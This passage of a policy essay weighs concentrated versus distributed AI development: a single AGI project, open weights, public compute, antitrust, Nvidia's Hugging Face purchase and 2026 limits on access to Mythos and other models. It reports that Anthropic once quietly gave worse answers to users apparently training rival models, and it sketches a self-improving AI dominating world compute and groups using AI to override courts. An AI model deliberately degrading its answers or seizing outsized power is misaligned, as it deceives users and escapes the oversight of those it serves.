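Transferring shares now would also give people something to defend while they still have jobs and votes. Someone who owns a share can sue a company for withholding a payment, which someone promised a gift usually can't do. But a small group that had replaced the police and the army with AI could ignore the court and cancel the shares as easily as it could cancel charitable grants.

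## Spreading access to AI and ownership of it

If no small group had much stronger AI than everyone else, it would be harder for anyone to seize a state or cancel other people's shares. One way to prevent such a gap is to have many developers and let more people use, copy and inspect what they build. But that would also put dangerous capabilities in more hands, and the developers might race each other harder. Fewer developers could reduce both problems, but one of them could then dominate everyone else more easily.

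### The case for a single project

Some people want only one organisation to build the most advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium with a monopoly on this work. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Others have proposed a single American or Western project, partly to build the most advanced AI before China does.

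A project with no competitors has less reason to skip safety tests, and having only one project leaves thieves with fewer targets. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses a model is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A single project would be safer from theft as long as its own risk stayed below 41%.

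A single AGI project might not be more secure than several, because it would be a more tempting target. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that attackers might try harder and start earlier. Merging the American developers would combine their computing power, which could give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to pause. But China might merge its own developers in response, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it awkward to pause. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals look for faults in each other's models.

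Forethought worries most about the project's power. With no Western rival, people outside the project might lack the expertise to expose misconduct, and the project would have no commercial need to sell its best model. The project's designers could let many companies adapt the model and compete to sell it, but the project could later withdraw that permission without losing customers to a competitor. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that after a fast intelligence explosion, the leading project could choose whether to share power.

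Forethought tentatively concludes that a single AI project would be worse than several, but stresses its uncertainty. It doesn't sell AI, but it specialises in the danger of concentrated power and may give it extra weight. 80,000 Hours points out that competing to become the single project could make developers take bigger risks.

### What wide access assumes

Mark Zuckerberg argues for wide access to AI in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He expects wide access to improve cybersecurity too, because AI would help everybody repair their software.

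Two people with the same AI are not equally powerful if one can afford to run it a thousand times as much. Meta plans to offer a free version and sell extra computing power by auction. Zuckerberg's argument that the police and the army will be able to get more out of the same models than criminals can depends on this inequality in computing power, which is less reassuring to people who fear the government.

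Equal access also protects software only under certain conditions. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws and an AI model finds 90 of them. If the owner runs the model first and repairs those 90, an attacker with the same model may find nothing, because the model misses the same ten flaws. But if each run finds a different random 90%, the attacker will find about nine of the remaining ten, and a single flaw may be enough to break into the program.

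The owner also has to repair the flaws in time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding such flaws. They found more than 10,000 serious ones within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic now considers checking and repairing them the main bottleneck. This supports giving defenders a head start, but is little evidence of who would win in the long run.

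Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects defenders to win in the end. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that if everyone has AI that finds software flaws, developers can fix them before release. He also thinks societies could defend themselves against engineered diseases. He roughly estimates that cleaner air would reduce transmission 4-fold, quick detection 3-fold, and stronger immune systems 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. That reduction would lower the number to one at most, so outbreaks would tend to die out.

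One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* doubted that anyone would build such defences before a disaster, since even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in them. Copying a software patch costs almost nothing, but somebody has to install air filters in every building. The case for openness is therefore much stronger for software than for biology. Zuckerberg suggests controlling dangerous materials and changing course if harmful examples appear. But the first harmful example might be a pandemic, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

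### When one developer pulls ahead

Buterin's argument depends on nobody getting very far ahead. He thinks defence becomes unrealistic if one actor does. Zuckerberg acknowledges a similar problem, suggesting that an AI that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity.

If such an AI runs on a fraction f of the world's compute and uses it m times as efficiently as everyone else, its share of the world's effective compute is

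mf / (mf + 1 − f)

With m = 100, an AI running on 2% of the world's compute would have 67% of total effective compute. About 1% would be enough to match everyone else combined.

In his Meta essay, Zuckerberg argues that companies such as his should put some compute into self-improvement, to stay competitive, and most of it into serving individual users. But the users' compute would provide a counterweight only if they also got the more efficient algorithms. He thinks the most dangerous course is for developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. This is a good argument against secrecy, but Meta's promise to share is voluntary.

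### Who would benefit from openness

Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter of 2026, but Zuckerberg's essay on AI never mentions advertising, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. A company with that income can afford to give away models that its competitors have to sell. Zuckerberg also defends distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation helps companies that are behind, so restricting it favors the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

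Andy Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells tools for building on open models, and an institute that funds open AI research. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading work only if a few companies let them. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* proposes a research commons, funded by governments and donors, that would give scientists from many institutions computing power and access to the best models. His institute could well play a part in the commons.

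Buterin made his fortune from a technology whose appeal is that no central authority runs it, but he doesn't think openness alone justifies speeding up frontier AI. He thinks slowing down superintelligence would be good, perhaps through a treaty on advanced chips.

In 2021 he also gave a very large sum in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, which now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the institute's October 2025 statement, under which the ban would last until most scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the institute, answered Zuckerberg's essay by calling for a government-led pause, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

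A ban on superintelligence that everyone obeyed would avoid the choice between few and many developers. But it would need inspectors with access to the world's largest data centres, and it would leave existing AI with its present owners. Buterin warns that armed forces will demand an exemption from any treaty. If they got one, the ban would create the monopoly that people fear from a single project.

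### Opening one layer at a time

Governments can choose among several measures that fall between a single project and complete openness. Each opens only part of the AI industry.

| Measure | What it opens | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The finished model, which people can run and adapt | Chips, usually the training data, and decisions about the next model |
| Public compute | Chips for researchers and small firms | The companies' best models and the largest training runs |
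| Competition law | Markets where a firm abuses its position or wants to buy another company | A lead that a firm builds by itself |
| Required access | A leading model, for particular rivals or auditors | Ownership and decisions about training |
| Data centres in several democracies | More places to run AI | The model itself, unless the host country may keep a copy |

**Open weights.** A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least 13 H100s. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the 1970s, when computers were getting smaller and spreading out, with AI's move into ever larger data centres. Smaller open models need fewer chips, but even the best open models trail the frontier by several months.

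Users also depend on the developer for the next version. Meta built its reputation on open models, then kept its stronger Muse Spark closed. In August 2026 it released the open Muse Glimmer and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, but it could keep later models closed.

An antitrust case gives some idea of what open weights might achieve. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly Bell had to license all its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that other companies then innovated more, but not in telecommunications, which Bell still dominated. Open weights may similarly help hospitals and film studios more than firms that want to compete with the leading developers.

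**Public compute.** Konwinski admits that his research commons would have a smaller budget than the largest companies, but he hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards new designs and safety methods that the companies overlook. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 chips. Anthropic raised about three and a half times as much in one share offering. A public body with €20 billion could still train useful models and check the companies' claims, though the officials who allocated its chips would gain some power over researchers.

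**Competition law** works slowly, while the lead in AI can change hands within weeks. The United States sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain, the European Union, France, South Korea and China have all examined Nvidia, but *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) finds that these efforts have largely stalled. Governments that want to build AI infrastructure quickly need Nvidia's chips, which makes them reluctant to confront it.

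**Required access.** In the Google case, the judge ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors. A similar order could require an AI developer to serve its rivals on fair terms. Konwinski describes how Anthropic adopted a policy of quietly giving worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models, then dropped it after researchers objected. OpenAI plans to stop supplying the coding tool Cursor in November 2026 because SpaceX bought the company that makes it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). A duty to serve rivals would prevent such exclusions, but it could also force a developer to supply a company it had good reason to distrust.

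80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in several democracies so that more countries have the power to run AI. A data centre would give its host country little independence if an American company could switch off the models inside. The host would need open models or a legal right to keep a copy, though each copy is another that somebody could steal.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, hosts over three million models and has 18 million users. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the yearly revenue estimated in Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l'IA ?*. That price makes more sense if Nvidia mainly wants to reach the developers, many of whom also choose chips.

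Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, would also own the main site where people find open models. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang promised to keep supporting other firms' chips and not to require Nvidia's. Critics replied that Nvidia could still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. Anyone who has downloaded a model would keep it, and other sites could host copies, but moving 18 million people elsewhere would be hard.

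The chief executive of Hugging Face says he was the one who approached Huang. The site's users had no vote, so competition authorities are the main outside check. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department might take no action. Trump has disclosed that he owns Nvidia stock, although NDTV found no indication that he is involved. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, so regulators still have time to make Huang's promises a binding condition.

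### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Its launch partners included Amazon, Google, Nvidia and other large companies, some of which are also Anthropic investors. These companies run so much of the world's software that any sensible selection would probably have included them. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and for most of them the company estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

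Those criteria are reasonable, but Anthropic also expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access. In September, OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to selected users.

In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the government's own use of Mythos was part of the concern. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). At the time, officials were trying to get federal agencies access to Mythos and also to blacklist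 Anthropic.

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the government's letter did not specify the security concern. The Commerce Department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the controls on 30 June.

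| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Stated criteria | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Anthropic | Harm from an attack; the user's own security | No appeal process announced |
| Opposing 70 more users | White House | Security and computing power | Anthropic could only negotiate |
| Barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | National security, without details | Anthropic, within narrow limits |
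| Limiting GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities | OpenAI | OpenAI's own risk threshold | No appeal process announced |
| Selling Hugging Face to Nvidia | The two companies, if regulators allow it | Effect on competition | The companies, in court |

American export control law exempts most such orders from the usual court review of agencies' decisions, though a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Customers had even less recourse. A hospital abroad that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a dispute it knew nothing about. In these cases, the companies and the government made urgent decisions about other people's security that nobody independent could quickly overrule, though the cases don't show that anyone abused their power.

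### Sharing dangerous capabilities among several bodies

80,000 Hours proposes that developers share their models' best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. For example, everyone might be able to use a model to help design medicines, while only a few institutions could use its knowledge of dangerous viruses.

Giving copies of a model to more trusted bodies makes a monopoly less likely but a leak more likely. If each body has a 2% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 4% with two bodies and 18% with ten. The bodies could instead use the model on the developer's computers, which would reduce the risk of theft. But then the developer could cut them off, so the law would have to guarantee their access.

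The independence of the bodies also matters. Zuckerberg wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. That would help against hackers, but it would also give the executive branch an early advantage over legislators, courts and the public, which is dangerous if a president might try to seize power. Giving legislators and an independent auditor the same versions at the same time would reduce that advantage.

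Someone must also decide which capabilities are dangerous, and a developer could give that label to anything it would rather keep for itself. To guard against this, restrictions could expire after, say, a year unless an independent panel renewed them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, so a much longer restriction might keep out honest users without stopping attackers.

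### Evidence that could settle the choice

If Anthropic's forecast is right, other companies' models will match Mythos between December 2026 and June 2027, and some may lack safeguards. If damage from cyberattacks then hardly rises, the case for restricting such models will be much weaker. Defenders will need longer head starts if attackers exploit flaws faster than hospitals and water companies can repair them.

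Researchers should run the same test in biology without waiting for an epidemic. They can give beginners a harmless laboratory task and compare those who use an open model with those who don't. If the model's users did much better, that would count against releasing its weights. Evidence that cities were installing better ventilation and disease detection would strengthen the case for openness.

The best way to spread access also depends on how far the leading developers' internal models are ahead of the ones they release. If the gap grows large, letting outsiders download last year's model will do little to restrain these developers, and outsiders will need access to the unreleased models. If the gap stays at a few months, open weights and ordinary competition may be enough, and it will be harder to justify giving a single project a monopoly in the name of safety.
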